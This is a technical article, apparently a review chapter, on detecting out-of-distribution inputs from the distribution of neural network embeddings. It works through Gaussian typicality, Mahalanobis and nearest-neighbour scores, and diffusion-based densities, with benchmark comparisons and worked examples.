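# Out-of-distribution detection from the distribution of a neural network's embeddings

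## Embeddings, target distributions and how detectors are judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not resemble a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed because a neural network returns an answer for any input of the right shape. An animal classifier given a photograph of a car still outputs an animal label, often with high confidence. A detector runs alongside the network and flags such inputs, so that the system can withhold its answer or hand the case to a person. One family of detectors compares a vector that the network computes from the input with the vectors it computes from the training data.

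In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, for example, Das and Chaudhari (2026) trained a network on ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, without using the category labels. They then gave it pictures from very different sources, including chest X-rays. The network turns every picture, whether a photograph or an X-ray, into 256 numbers. Detection can work only if the X-ray's numbers fall where those of photographs rarely do.

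A network of this kind, called an *encoder*, maps each input to a vector with a fixed number of entries, *d*, here 256. This vector is the input's *embedding*. The *embedding norm*, which some papers call the magnitude, is the vector's geometric length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source as the training data and *out-of-distribution* otherwise.

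Running the encoder over the whole training set gives a cloud of points in *d*-dimensional space, whose distribution is the *aggregate embedding distribution*. "Aggregate" distinguishes it from the small distribution that some encoders also attach to each input, which can behave quite differently. By default, the cloud takes whatever shape suits the training task. Some researchers instead choose a shape beforehand, the *target distribution* or *prior*, and add a penalty that pushes the cloud towards it. This is called *prior matching*. Das and Chaudhari, for example, used a penalty that pushes the norms and directions of the embeddings towards those of a Gaussian. If the penalty works, the distribution of ordinary embeddings is known before any data arrive, which is useful for detection. But the penalty acts only on training images, so it doesn't control where the encoder places the embedding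 of an X-ray.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of detectors for image classifiers, gives a more precise definition of OOD than "from a different source". One distribution is OOD relative to another if practically all of its probability lies in regions where the other has practically none. For example, pictures of cars are OOD for a dataset of animals. A detector consists of a *detection score* $S(x)$, which is a number computed from the input $x$, and a threshold $\lambda$. It flags $x$ when $S(x) \ge \lambda$.

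The designer has to choose $S$ without seeing the OOD data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study a learner that trains only on examples from the in-distribution source and is tested on a mixture of that source and an unknown one. They prove that if the learner knows only that the two sources never produce the same input, no algorithm can learn to separate them in every case, even with no preset limit on the number of training examples, because any finite sample fits infinitely many pairs of sources. Detection becomes learnable if a gap of at least some fixed width separates the two sources. Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about where unfamiliar inputs fall, and for detectors that use embeddings, this is an assumption about the encoder.

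Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate *semantic shift*, a change in what the input shows, from *covariate shift*, a change only in how it looks. For an animal classifier, a new species is a semantic shift and a blurred photograph of a familiar dog is a covariate shift. The chest X-ray is both. Whether a detector should flag the blurred dog depends on the detector's purpose. A camera on an assembly line may be there to catch changes in appearance, but Zhang and colleagues count the blurred dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still call it a dog. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that modern detectors could not catch a large share of new classes without also flagging a large share of images that had changed only in appearance.

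OOD inputs are also divided into *near-OOD*, which closely resemble the training data, and *far-OOD*, which hardly resemble it at all. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. They could not sort the test sets for ImageNet by meaning because it has a thousand classes, so they classed the sets on which existing detectors did worse as near-OOD and the others as far-OOD.

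### AUROC and FPR95

Papers mostly report results with two metrics. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. *FPR95* (false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses at random scores about 95%.

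Suppose six photographs receive scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and four X-rays receive 6, 7, 9 and 10, where a higher score means more unusual. Pairing each photograph with each X-ray gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The X-rays at 9 and 10 outscore all six photographs, and those at 6 and 7 outscore five each. The X-ray therefore has the higher score in 22 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92.

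For FPR95, the threshold has to accept at least 95% of the photographs. Five out of six is only 83%, so it must accept all six, which puts it just above 8. It then also accepts the X-rays at 6 and 7, so FPR95 is 2/4, or 50%. Both errors are due to the one unusual photograph that scores 8. If it scored 5.5 instead, AUROC would rise to 1 and FPR95 would fall to zero. AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas FPR95 depends on the most unusual few per cent of the ordinary data, so a detector can do very well on one and only moderately well on the other.

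Papers differ in which group they call "positive". *EulerLoRA* (2026) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents, treats anomalies as positive. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of them and reports the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm. On the toy scores, catching all four X-rays requires flagging every input that scores 6 or more. This also flags one photograph in six, so the same detector now has an FPR95 of 17%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

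Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are, which can matter most in deployment. Among 10,000 inputs of which ten are OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs raises about 500 false alarms to catch at most ten real cases. Results also depend heavily on the OOD test set. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) graded subsets of a larger ImageNet collection by how far their content departs from the training classes, and most detectors gained nearly 40% in AUROC between the smallest departure and the largest. An AUROC means little without the name of its test set, or if the designers tuned the detector on the same OOD data they used to test it, which Zhang and colleagues found to be widespread. Their benchmark sets aside separate OOD images for tuning.

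### The shape of a Gaussian in many dimensions

The commonest target distribution is the *isotropic Gaussian*, a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction and no correlations. With mean zero and variance one, each of the *d* entries of the embedding $u$ is an independent draw from the ordinary bell curve, and the density at $u$ is

$$p(u) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\, e^{-\|u\|^2/2}.$$

The density depends only on the norm $\|u\|$ and is highest at the origin. Even so, in 256 dimensions most samples lie far from the origin, unlike in one or two dimensions, where most lie fairly near it.

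The squared norm is the sum of the squares of *d* standard normal draws. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean *d* and variance 2*d*. For *d* = 256, the mean is 256 and the standard deviation is about 23. The norm itself follows the *chi distribution with d degrees of freedom*. Its mean is very close to $\sqrt{d}$ = 16 and its standard deviation is about 0.7, so roughly 95% of samples have norms between 14.6 and 17.4. As *d* grows, the mean norm increases, reaching about 100 at *d* = 10,000, but the standard deviation stays near 0.7, so the shell on which the samples lie gets thinner relative to its radius.

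Samples almost never fall near the dense centre because there is so little volume there. The probability that a sample falls in a thin shell at radius $r$ is the density there times the shell's volume, which grows as $r^{d-1}$. Going from radius 8 to radius 16 lowers the density by a factor of about $10^{42}$ and raises the volume by a factor of $2^{255}$, about $10^{77}$. A norm near 16 is therefore about $10^{35}$ times as likely as a norm near 8.

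The logarithm of the density is

$$\log p(u) = -\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac12\|u\|^2 .$$

At the origin the last term is zero, and at a typical point it is −256/2 = −128. The log-density at the origin is therefore 128 nats higher than at a typical sample (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). The density is about $10^{55}$ times as high, yet samples almost never fall near the origin. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian over images, centred on a plain grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density of any image, but none of the samples resemble it.

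Their term for the region where samples do fall is the *typical set*, which they take from information theory. A point belongs to it if its negative log-density is within some small $\epsilon$ of the average over the whole distribution, the entropy. For the isotropic Gaussian the entropy is $\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{d}{2}$, the constants cancel, and the condition becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\bigl|\,\|u\|^2 - d\,\bigr| \le \epsilon ,$$

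which describes a shell around the radius $\sqrt d$. High density and typicality are different properties, and the origin has the first without the second.

Typicality was originally defined for long sequences of draws. It applies to a single vector here only because the vector's *d* independent entries can be treated as a sequence. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that the notion is hard to extend to distributions whose components depend on one another. Raw images have such a distribution, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related. Embeddings that followed an isotropic Gaussian would avoid the problem, which is one reason to want that target.

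The Gaussian is also closely related to another popular target, the uniform distribution on a sphere. Rotating an isotropic Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so no direction is more likely than any other. Das and Chaudhari state that a vector is standard Gaussian exactly when its norm follows the chi distribution, its direction is uniform on the sphere, and norm and direction are independent. After every vector is divided by $\sqrt d$, the squared norm has mean 1 and variance 2/*d*. Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) show this in *Gaussian Embeddings*, where they prove that the rescaled Gaussian converges to the uniform distribution on the unit sphere as *d* grows. At *d* = 256, the rescaled norms vary by only about 4%, and two random directions are nearly perpendicular, since their inner product has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/16. The rescaled Gaussian differs from the uniform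 distribution on the sphere only in the small variation of its norm, which any method that scales each embedding to length 1 removes.

### Two simple scores

If the embeddings follow a known Gaussian, the obvious detection score is the negative log-density, which flags inputs whose embeddings have low density under that Gaussian. A *norm test* instead flags embeddings whose norm is unlikely under the chi distribution. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) gives a two-sided version, $\bigl|\,\|u\| - \sqrt d\,\bigr|$. For *d* = 256, with thresholds that accept nearly all in-distribution inputs, the two scores compare as follows.

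| Embedding norm | Log-density relative to a typical point | Log-density score | Two-sided norm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 nats higher | accepts | flags |
| 12 | 56 nats higher | accepts | flags |
| 16 | equal | accepts | accepts |
| 20 | 72 nats lower | flags | flags |

The scores agree about embeddings that lie too far out but give opposite results for embeddings that lie too far in. Das and Chaudhari expect most unfamiliar images to lie too far in, because their training method gives smaller norms to images whose crops and distortions produce conflicting embeddings. If they are right about X-rays, the log-density score rates an X-ray as *more* ordinary than a typical training photograph. They therefore test only the lower tail of the norm distribution. Under the target, 5% of ordinary images should have a norm below about 14.8, so the threshold comes from a formula and requires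 no calibration data, but it is inaccurate to the extent that the real embeddings don't match the target.

Both scores depend only on the norm, so they can miss embeddings that are unusual in other ways. For example, if an embedding's first entry is 16 and its other 255 entries are zero, its norm and log-density are exactly typical, so neither score flags it. Yet a standard Gaussian would almost never produce an entry sixteen standard deviations from its mean. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models, notes that a typical Gaussian sample has many statistics near their expected values, including the likelihood. A test could check other statistics in addition to the likelihood.

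### Four approaches and three disputes

A single Gaussian is one of several possible target distributions. Variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs, have long used it. Newer encoders that do no reconstruction are trained toward it with penalties such as SIGReg, which compares one-dimensional projections of the embeddings with a Gaussian. Other methods fix every embedding at length 1 and spread the embeddings evenly over the sphere. Where class labels exist, training can give each class its own compact cluster, so that an unfamiliar input may fall between clusters.

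The remaining approach, a *post-hoc method*, fits a distribution or a score to the embeddings of an already trained encoder, without imposing a target distribution on them. For example, it can fit one Gaussian per class and measure the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the distance from a mean in units of the spread of the data in each direction. It can also use the *k-nearest-neighbour distance*, the distance from an embedding to its *k*-th closest training embedding, which doesn't require fitting a distribution.

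Researchers disagree about whether low density marks unfamiliar inputs. Balestriero and colleagues argue that an encoder can produce Gaussian embeddings only by learning the density of its training data, and they propose using that density to find outliers. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) takes the opposite view. Nalisnick and colleagues turned to typicality because generative models had assigned higher likelihood to some unfamiliar datasets than to their own training data.

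The encoder can also make detection fail. Training pushes the encoder to keep the information its task requires, and if it has learned to ignore blur, blur can't be detected from the embedding. In the extreme case, called *feature collapse*, the encoder maps different inputs, including OOD ones, to almost the same embedding. If an X-ray's embedding lands among those of the photographs, no score computed from the embedding can detect it, however well the distribution of embeddings matches its target.

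Even when the encoder keeps the necessary information, it is unclear whether imposing a distribution on the embeddings during training works better than fitting one afterwards. Imposing a target distribution makes the score simple and the threshold known in advance, but it constrains the encoder and may reduce accuracy or lose information. Fitting a distribution afterwards doesn't constrain the encoder, but the fit has to match whatever shape the embeddings have after training.

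## Leaving the encoder alone and fitting a distribution afterwards

Few people who need a detector trained the encoder themselves. The strongest encoders are trained for a long time on very large datasets, some of them not public, so retraining one to give its embeddings a convenient distribution is usually infeasible. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give this as the reason practitioners mostly use post-hoc methods.

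A post-hoc method runs the training data through the finished encoder once, stores or summarises the embeddings, and scores each new input against them. The encoder's weights don't change, so a classifier built on it keeps the same accuracy. If a better encoder comes out, the simpler scores take only minutes to refit. But each score depends on an assumption about how training arranged the embeddings, and much of the work since 2018 has investigated where these assumptions fail.

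### Mahalanobis distance

Early detectors for classifiers mostly used the output probabilities. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses the embedding instead, which in a classifier usually means the vector just before the final layer. The final softmax layer gives class $c$ a probability proportional to $\exp(w_c^\top u + b_c)$, where $u$ is the embedding and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are learned.

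Suppose now that the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_c$, and that all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records the variance in each direction and the correlations. If $\pi_c$ is the share of inputs that belong to class $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c \mid u) \propto \pi_c \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (u-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (u-\mu_c)\right).$$

Multiplying out the square produces a term $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u$ that is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The remaining terms are linear in $u$, with $w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and $b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c$. The classifier for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance is therefore exactly a softmax classifier. A softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian classes, because its embeddings can have any distribution, and Lee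 and colleagues say only that the embeddings "might" be Gaussian. But the derivation shows why output probabilities make poor detectors. The cancelled term grows as $u$ moves away from the data, so without it an embedding can lie far from every class and still receive a probability near 1 for one of them.

The *class-conditional Mahalanobis score* keeps that term. It takes three steps:

1. Average the training embeddings of each class to get $\mu_c$.
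2. Subtract from every training embedding the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the differences together.
3. For a new embedding, compute the squared distance to each class and keep the smallest:

$$D_c(u) = (u-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu_c), \qquad S_{\text{Maha}}(u) = \min_c D_c(u).$$

Up to a constant, $-\tfrac12 D_c(u)$ is the log-density of $u$ under the Gaussian for class $c$. The score therefore flags inputs that have low density even under the class that fits them best.

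On its own, the Mahalanobis score was only moderately good. Lee and colleagues got an FPR95 of 45% with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the OOD data. The highest softmax probability gave 68%, but ODIN, an existing method that adjusts the input and the outputs, gave 13%. The Mahalanobis figure fell below 4% when they also nudged each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it and combined the distances from several layers of the network. Later researchers mostly dropped the extra layers and kept the final embedding. The best support for the Gaussian model came from a side result, that assigning each image to the class with the smallest distance was as accurate as using the softmax layer.

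### Directions that all classes share

In the Mahalanobis score, every direction counts equally once its spread has been divided out. Let $v_j$ be the directions along which $\Sigma$ has no correlations and $\lambda_j$ the variances along them. Then

$$D_c(u) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}, \qquad l_j = v_j^\top (u-\mu_c).$$

If the Gaussian assumption holds, each term averages 1 for an ordinary member of class $c$, and the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which has a standard deviation of about 23 for $d = 256$. An input from a new class that lies four standard deviations from the class mean in a single direction adds only about 16 to the sum, less than this ordinary variation.

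Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. The OOD images stood out along the 120 directions of largest variance. Along the rest they looked like the training data, and those directions made up so much of the total that AUROC was only 0.75. The remedy is to fit one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training embeddings regardless of class, and to subtract the distance under it:

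$$S_{\text{rel}}(u) = \min_c D_c(u) - D_0(u), \qquad D_0(u) = (u-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(u-\mu_0).$$

The *relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts the embedding's distance under a Gaussian fitted to all the training data from its distance to the nearest class. The two Gaussians are nearly the same along directions in which the classes don't differ, so those terms cancel. Little is subtracted along directions that separate the classes, because the overall covariance $\Sigma_0$ also includes the spread between class means. The score amounts to a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and the training data as a whole. It raised AUROC to 0.81 on the CIFAR pair, from 0.53 to 0.69 on genomic sequences, and from 0.83 to 1 in a simulation where only one direction distinguished the OOD data.

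Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the genomics network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, but the AUROC of the plain score fell from 0.66 to 0.53. The relative score improved along with accuracy.

The cancellation also makes the relative score miss inputs that are unusual only along the shared directions, however far out they lie, because such inputs add the same amount to both distances. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) suggests that those directions can matter a lot, because a single Gaussian fitted without class labels detected OOD images almost as well as the class-conditional version. Ren and colleagues point out that this earlier work concentrated on far-OOD data. The two findings are consistent if far-OOD images differ from the training data in many general ways, while near-OOD images differ mainly in the features that distinguish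 the classes. Fine-tuning an encoder on the in-distribution labels removed most of the relative score's advantage. With a fine-tuned vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the plain score reached 0.944 on the CIFAR pair and the relative score reached 0.931.

### Embedding norms and Mahalanobis++

The Mahalanobis score assumes that all classes share one covariance matrix, an assumption that often fails because classes differ in their embedding norms. Müller and Hein began with an unexpected difference between two ImageNet classifiers. SwinV2-B was more accurate than the other network, a vision transformer (87.1% against 84.5%), but using the Mahalanobis score, 58% of the images in NINCO, an OOD test set cleaned of ImageNet objects, were accepted as in-distribution for SwinV2-B, compared with 31% for the vision transformer.

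If each class were Gaussian, the squared norms of its embeddings would lie close to $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu_c\|^2$, where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances, just as samples from a standard Gaussian lie close to a thin shell. This was roughly true for the vision transformer, but in SwinV2-B the norms varied far more than they would under a Gaussian, both within and between classes.

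When classes differ in spread, a shared variance can make an ordinary input look more unusual than an OOD one. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the embeddings of the second are three times as long as those of the first and spread three times as widely. If the first class has a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, the second has a standard deviation of 3, and the shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. An OOD input four standard deviations from the mean of the first class then adds 4²/5 = 3.2 to the score along this direction, while an ordinary member of the second class, only two of its own standard deviations from its mean, adds 6²/5 = 7.2.

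In SwinV2-B, inputs with long embeddings received high scores and inputs with short ones received low scores, regardless of their source. Müller and Hein confirmed that length was responsible by rescaling the embeddings of OOD images, which made the images easier to detect when the embeddings were lengthened and harder when they were shortened. The same effect explains why the method fails on plain black or single-colour images, which activate the network weakly and so tend to have short embeddings.

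*Mahalanobis++* rescales every embedding to unit length, $\bar u = u/\|u\|$, computes the class means and shared covariance from the rescaled embeddings, and scores new inputs in the same way. On SwinV2-B, this halved the mismatch between the class variances and the shared variance, and FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58% to 31%. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD test sets, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the 44 classifiers improved. The largest improvement was for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. Its FPR95 fell from 95.5%, no better than guessing, to 44.5%. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with the same recipe as the one in the puzzle, and their norms were already well behaved.

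Dividing by the norm also discards any information the norm carries about the input. Das and Chaudhari's test relies entirely on the norm, because their training gives it a meaning. Without such training, its meaning varies. Some earlier researchers had found shorter embeddings for OOD images, but Müller and Hein show that this doesn't hold in general.

### Nearest neighbours

A different response to embeddings that aren't Gaussian is to stop describing their shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the embeddings of each class and rejected normality. They then scored inputs by their distance to the training embeddings themselves. The method scales every embedding to length 1, sorts the training embeddings by their distance from the new one, and reads off the *k*-th distance:

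$$S_{k\text{NN}}(u) = r_k(u) = \|\bar u - \bar u_{(k)}\|.$$

This is a density estimate in disguise. A ball of radius $r_k$ around the new embedding contains $k$ of the $N$ training embeddings. On a sphere in $d$ dimensions the volume of that ball grows as $r_k^{\,d-1}$, so the estimated density is

$$\hat p(u) = \frac{k}{N\,C\,r_k(u)^{d-1}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. A larger $r_k$ always means a lower estimated density, and ranking inputs by one is the same as ranking them by the other.

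Scaling embeddings to length 1 matters even more here than for Mahalanobis distance. Without it, FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher. The training embeddings in that network were longer than the OOD ones, and at a given angle, long vectors lie farther apart than short ones. For example, two embeddings of length 10 at an angle of 60° are 10 units apart, but if one has length 2, they are only 9.2 units apart. A short OOD embedding can therefore be closer to the training embeddings than they are to one another.

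The two kinds of distance can disagree. Suppose a class contains mugs photographed from the side and from above, and its embeddings form two clumps. Measured from the class mean, the training embeddings are (−6, 0), (−5, 1), (−5, −1), (−4, 0), (4, 0), (5, 1), (5, −1) and (6, 0), and a new input's embedding is (0, 0). The variance is 204/8 = 25.5 in the first coordinate and 4/8 = 0.5 in the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point $(a, b)$ is $a^2/25.5 + b^2/0.5$. The neighbour distance here uses *k* = 2 and embeddings at their original length, to keep the arithmetic simple.

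| Embedding | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to second-nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the new input | 0 | 4 |
| (±4, 0) | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| (±6, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (±5, ±1) | 2.98 | 1.41 |

The new input is more ordinary than any training image when scored by Mahalanobis distance, but more unusual than all of them when scored by neighbour distance. A Gaussian has its highest density at its mean, even if no data lie there. The neighbour distance is large in the gap, which is the better result if the class really has two clumps. But with only eight training images, the gap might be due to chance, and the Gaussian's high density there would then be correct.

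In practice, the method uses far more data and a larger *k*. Sun and colleagues used separate validation data to choose *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and *k* = 1,000 for ImageNet. Keeping only 1% of the ImageNet embeddings, with *k* reduced to 10, worked about as well as keeping all of them, so the method need not take much storage. The score needs no class labels. However, it treats all directions alike, and a class with few training embeddings will look sparser than a common one.

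On ImageNet in 2022, nearest neighbours beat Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50, with an average FPR95 of 55% against 87%. Three years later, Müller and Hein found the opposite on a ResNet-50 trained with a different recipe and evaluated on different OOD test sets, with 68% for nearest neighbours against 50% for plain Mahalanobis distance. Across their 44 classifiers, nearest neighbours averaged 48.9%, compared with 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. Both results are valid, but the rankings don't carry over to a new encoder. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) likewise found no score that was consistently good across encoders. The relative Mahalanobis score depended most on how compact the classes were, which varies between classifiers when training doesn't enforce it.

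### Fitting a more flexible density

Another option is to keep the idea of a density but fit one that can follow the data more closely. The smallest step is a *Gaussian mixture* in which each class has its own covariance. Iwata and Kumagai (2022), in *Meta-Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space*, use the score

$$S_{\text{mix}}(u) = -\log \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal N(u;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c),$$

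where $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density. With labelled data, the means and covariances come straight from averages, and adding a small constant to each variance keeps the matrices invertible. The class-conditional Mahalanobis score approximates the special case in which all classes are equally common and share one covariance, because the largest term dominates the sum. The mixture can also have more components than classes. In the mug example, one component per clump has a variance of 0.5 in both coordinates, and the new input is then at a squared distance of 50 from the nearer centre, while every training embedding is at 2.

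Class-specific mixtures are hard to fit on ImageNet because each class has too few images. For embeddings with 1,024 entries, one covariance matrix contains 524,800 separate numbers, and ImageNet has about 1,200 images per class to estimate them from. Iwata and Kumagai avoid this problem by training the encoder so that a mixture fits well, but their method is therefore not post-hoc. Müller and Hein report that nobody had made class-specific mixtures work as a post-hoc method on ImageNet.

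A *normalizing flow* drops the Gaussian shape altogether. It is an invertible network $g$ that learns to turn the embeddings into standard Gaussian noise, and the density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(u) = \log \mathcal N(g(u);\, 0, I) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial u}\right|.$$

The first term is the density of the transformed point. The second corrects for stretching, because where $g$ spreads nearby embeddings apart, their original density was higher. Ren and colleagues tried a small flow for each class on the CIFAR pair. The AUROC was 0.76, or 0.78 after subtracting the log-density of an overall flow. Both are slightly better than the plain Gaussian score (0.75) but worse than the relative one (0.81).

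A *diffusion model* does the same job gradually. During training, it receives embeddings with varying amounts of noise added and learns the gradient of the log-density at each noise level, the direction in which noisy embeddings become more probable. This gradient defines a smooth path $u(t)$ from an embedding at $t$ = 0 to pure noise at $t$ = 1, with velocity $f(u,t)$, and the log-density of the embedding is

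$$\log p_0(u(0)) = \log p_1(u(1)) + \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot f(u(t),t)\,dt .$$

Here $p_1$ is the Gaussian noise distribution, and the integral adds up how much the flow expands or contracts space along the way, as the determinant does for a normalizing flow.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) fitted such a model to the embeddings of frozen encoders, using ImageNet-1k for training and four OOD datasets for testing. The model took about 12 minutes to train on one graphics card and scored 1,500 embeddings per second. The table gives average AUROC. Only the Mahalanobis score uses class labels, so it has no entry for the last three encoders, which learned without labels.

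| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (transformer) | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.960 |
| Swin (transformer) | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50d (convolutional) | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.883 |
| RepVGG (convolutional) | 0.820 | 0.878 | 0.861 |
| BiT (convolutional) | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.866 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | – |
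| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | – |
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | – |

The headline result is for the ViT in the first row, where the diffusion model reached 0.964 when it was also given the class the ViT predicted, slightly ahead of every other method in the comparison. On the other five supervised encoders, the label-free version did worse than nearest neighbours, especially on the convolutional ones. Ding and colleagues suspect this is because convolutional embeddings have more dimensions, and they also note that those networks set negative values to zero, which makes the embeddings lopsided. Results differ much more between encoders than between scores. The same was true in a medical test, where the detector was fitted only to healthy tissue and had to flag tumours. Diffusion likelihood reached 0.89 with an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.61 with one trained on ordinary photographs.

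Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask when density should work for detecting OOD inputs. The best possible score ranks inputs by the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(u)/p_{\text{in}}(u)$ of the OOD density to the in-distribution density. If OOD embeddings are spread uniformly, the numerator is constant, so ranking by low in-distribution density is optimal. The proof is sound, but uniformity depends on the coordinates. Stretching one part of the space changes which points have high density, so the result applies only to an encoder that happens to spread OOD inputs evenly.

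Järve and colleagues used ResNet-18 encoders from the OpenOOD benchmark. On CIFAR-10 with near-OOD data, diffusion likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.91 for nearest neighbours and 0.69 for a Gaussian without correlations. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, diffusion likelihood fell to 0.52, barely above chance, while the Gaussian reached 0.71 and nearest neighbours 0.82. The diffusion model took almost 19 hours to train and the Gaussian less than a minute. Järve and colleagues think the diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. They may be right, as Ding and colleagues found with DINOv2 that diffusion models that fitted the training embeddings better also detected OOD data better. But a flexible model that can fail this badly without any sign of it in the in-distribution data is a riskier choice than a mean and a covariance.

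### Larger encoders and simpler scores

If the encoder matters more than the score, a good enough encoder might make the choice of score unimportant. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 59 pairings of a frozen encoder with a task, using two very different scores and no class labels. The first is the squared Mahalanobis distance under one Gaussian fitted to all the training embeddings. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the embeddings and computes

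$$T(u) = \frac{\|s(u)\|^2}{-\operatorname{tr}(\nabla s(u))},$$

where $s(u)$ is the model's estimate of the gradient of the log-density at a fixed, low noise level. For a standard Gaussian, $s(u) = -u$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T(u) = \|u\|^2/d$, which is close to 1 on the shell where samples fall and zero at the centre. ReSCOPED flags values of $T$ that are rare in the training data, whether too high or too low. It therefore extends the two-sided norm test to distributions of any shape.

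The table shows AUROC for encoders of increasing size. DINOv3 is a family of image encoders trained without labels, BERT is an older language model, and Qwen3 is a family of newer language models. The image task is to distinguish ImageNet-200 from two near-OOD sets, and the text task is to distinguish film reviews from text taken from other sources.

| Encoder | Task | Single Gaussian | ReSCOPED |
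|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | images | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| DINOv3 base | images | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| DINOv3 large | images | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| BERT | text | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | text | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | text | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | text | 0.951 | 0.949 |

With the largest encoders, the two scores are nearly equal. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED with the large DINOv3 reached 0.943, about what Ren and colleagues got with a transformer fine-tuned on the CIFAR-100 labels. This is the strongest evidence for leaving the encoder alone. Barkley and colleagues found that the in-distribution embeddings of the larger DINOv3 models spread out more, but the OOD embeddings moved outwards even further. The larger encoders didn't succeed by making the embeddings more Gaussian.

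Larger encoders aren't always better. On the film reviews, the old BERT with a single Gaussian beat every Qwen3 model, and for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the single Gaussian fell from 0.997 with the small DINOv3 to 0.983 with the large one. Two scores are also too few to show that the choice of score stops mattering in general. "Unfamiliar" has a narrower meaning here than it does for an encoder trained only on the in-distribution data, because DINOv3 learned from a huge and varied image collection before the Gaussian was fitted to its CIFAR-100 embeddings. It may well have seen many pictures like the out-of-distribution ones. These results are therefore weaker evidence about inputs that are new to the encoder itself.

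## Gaussian priors in variational autoencoders

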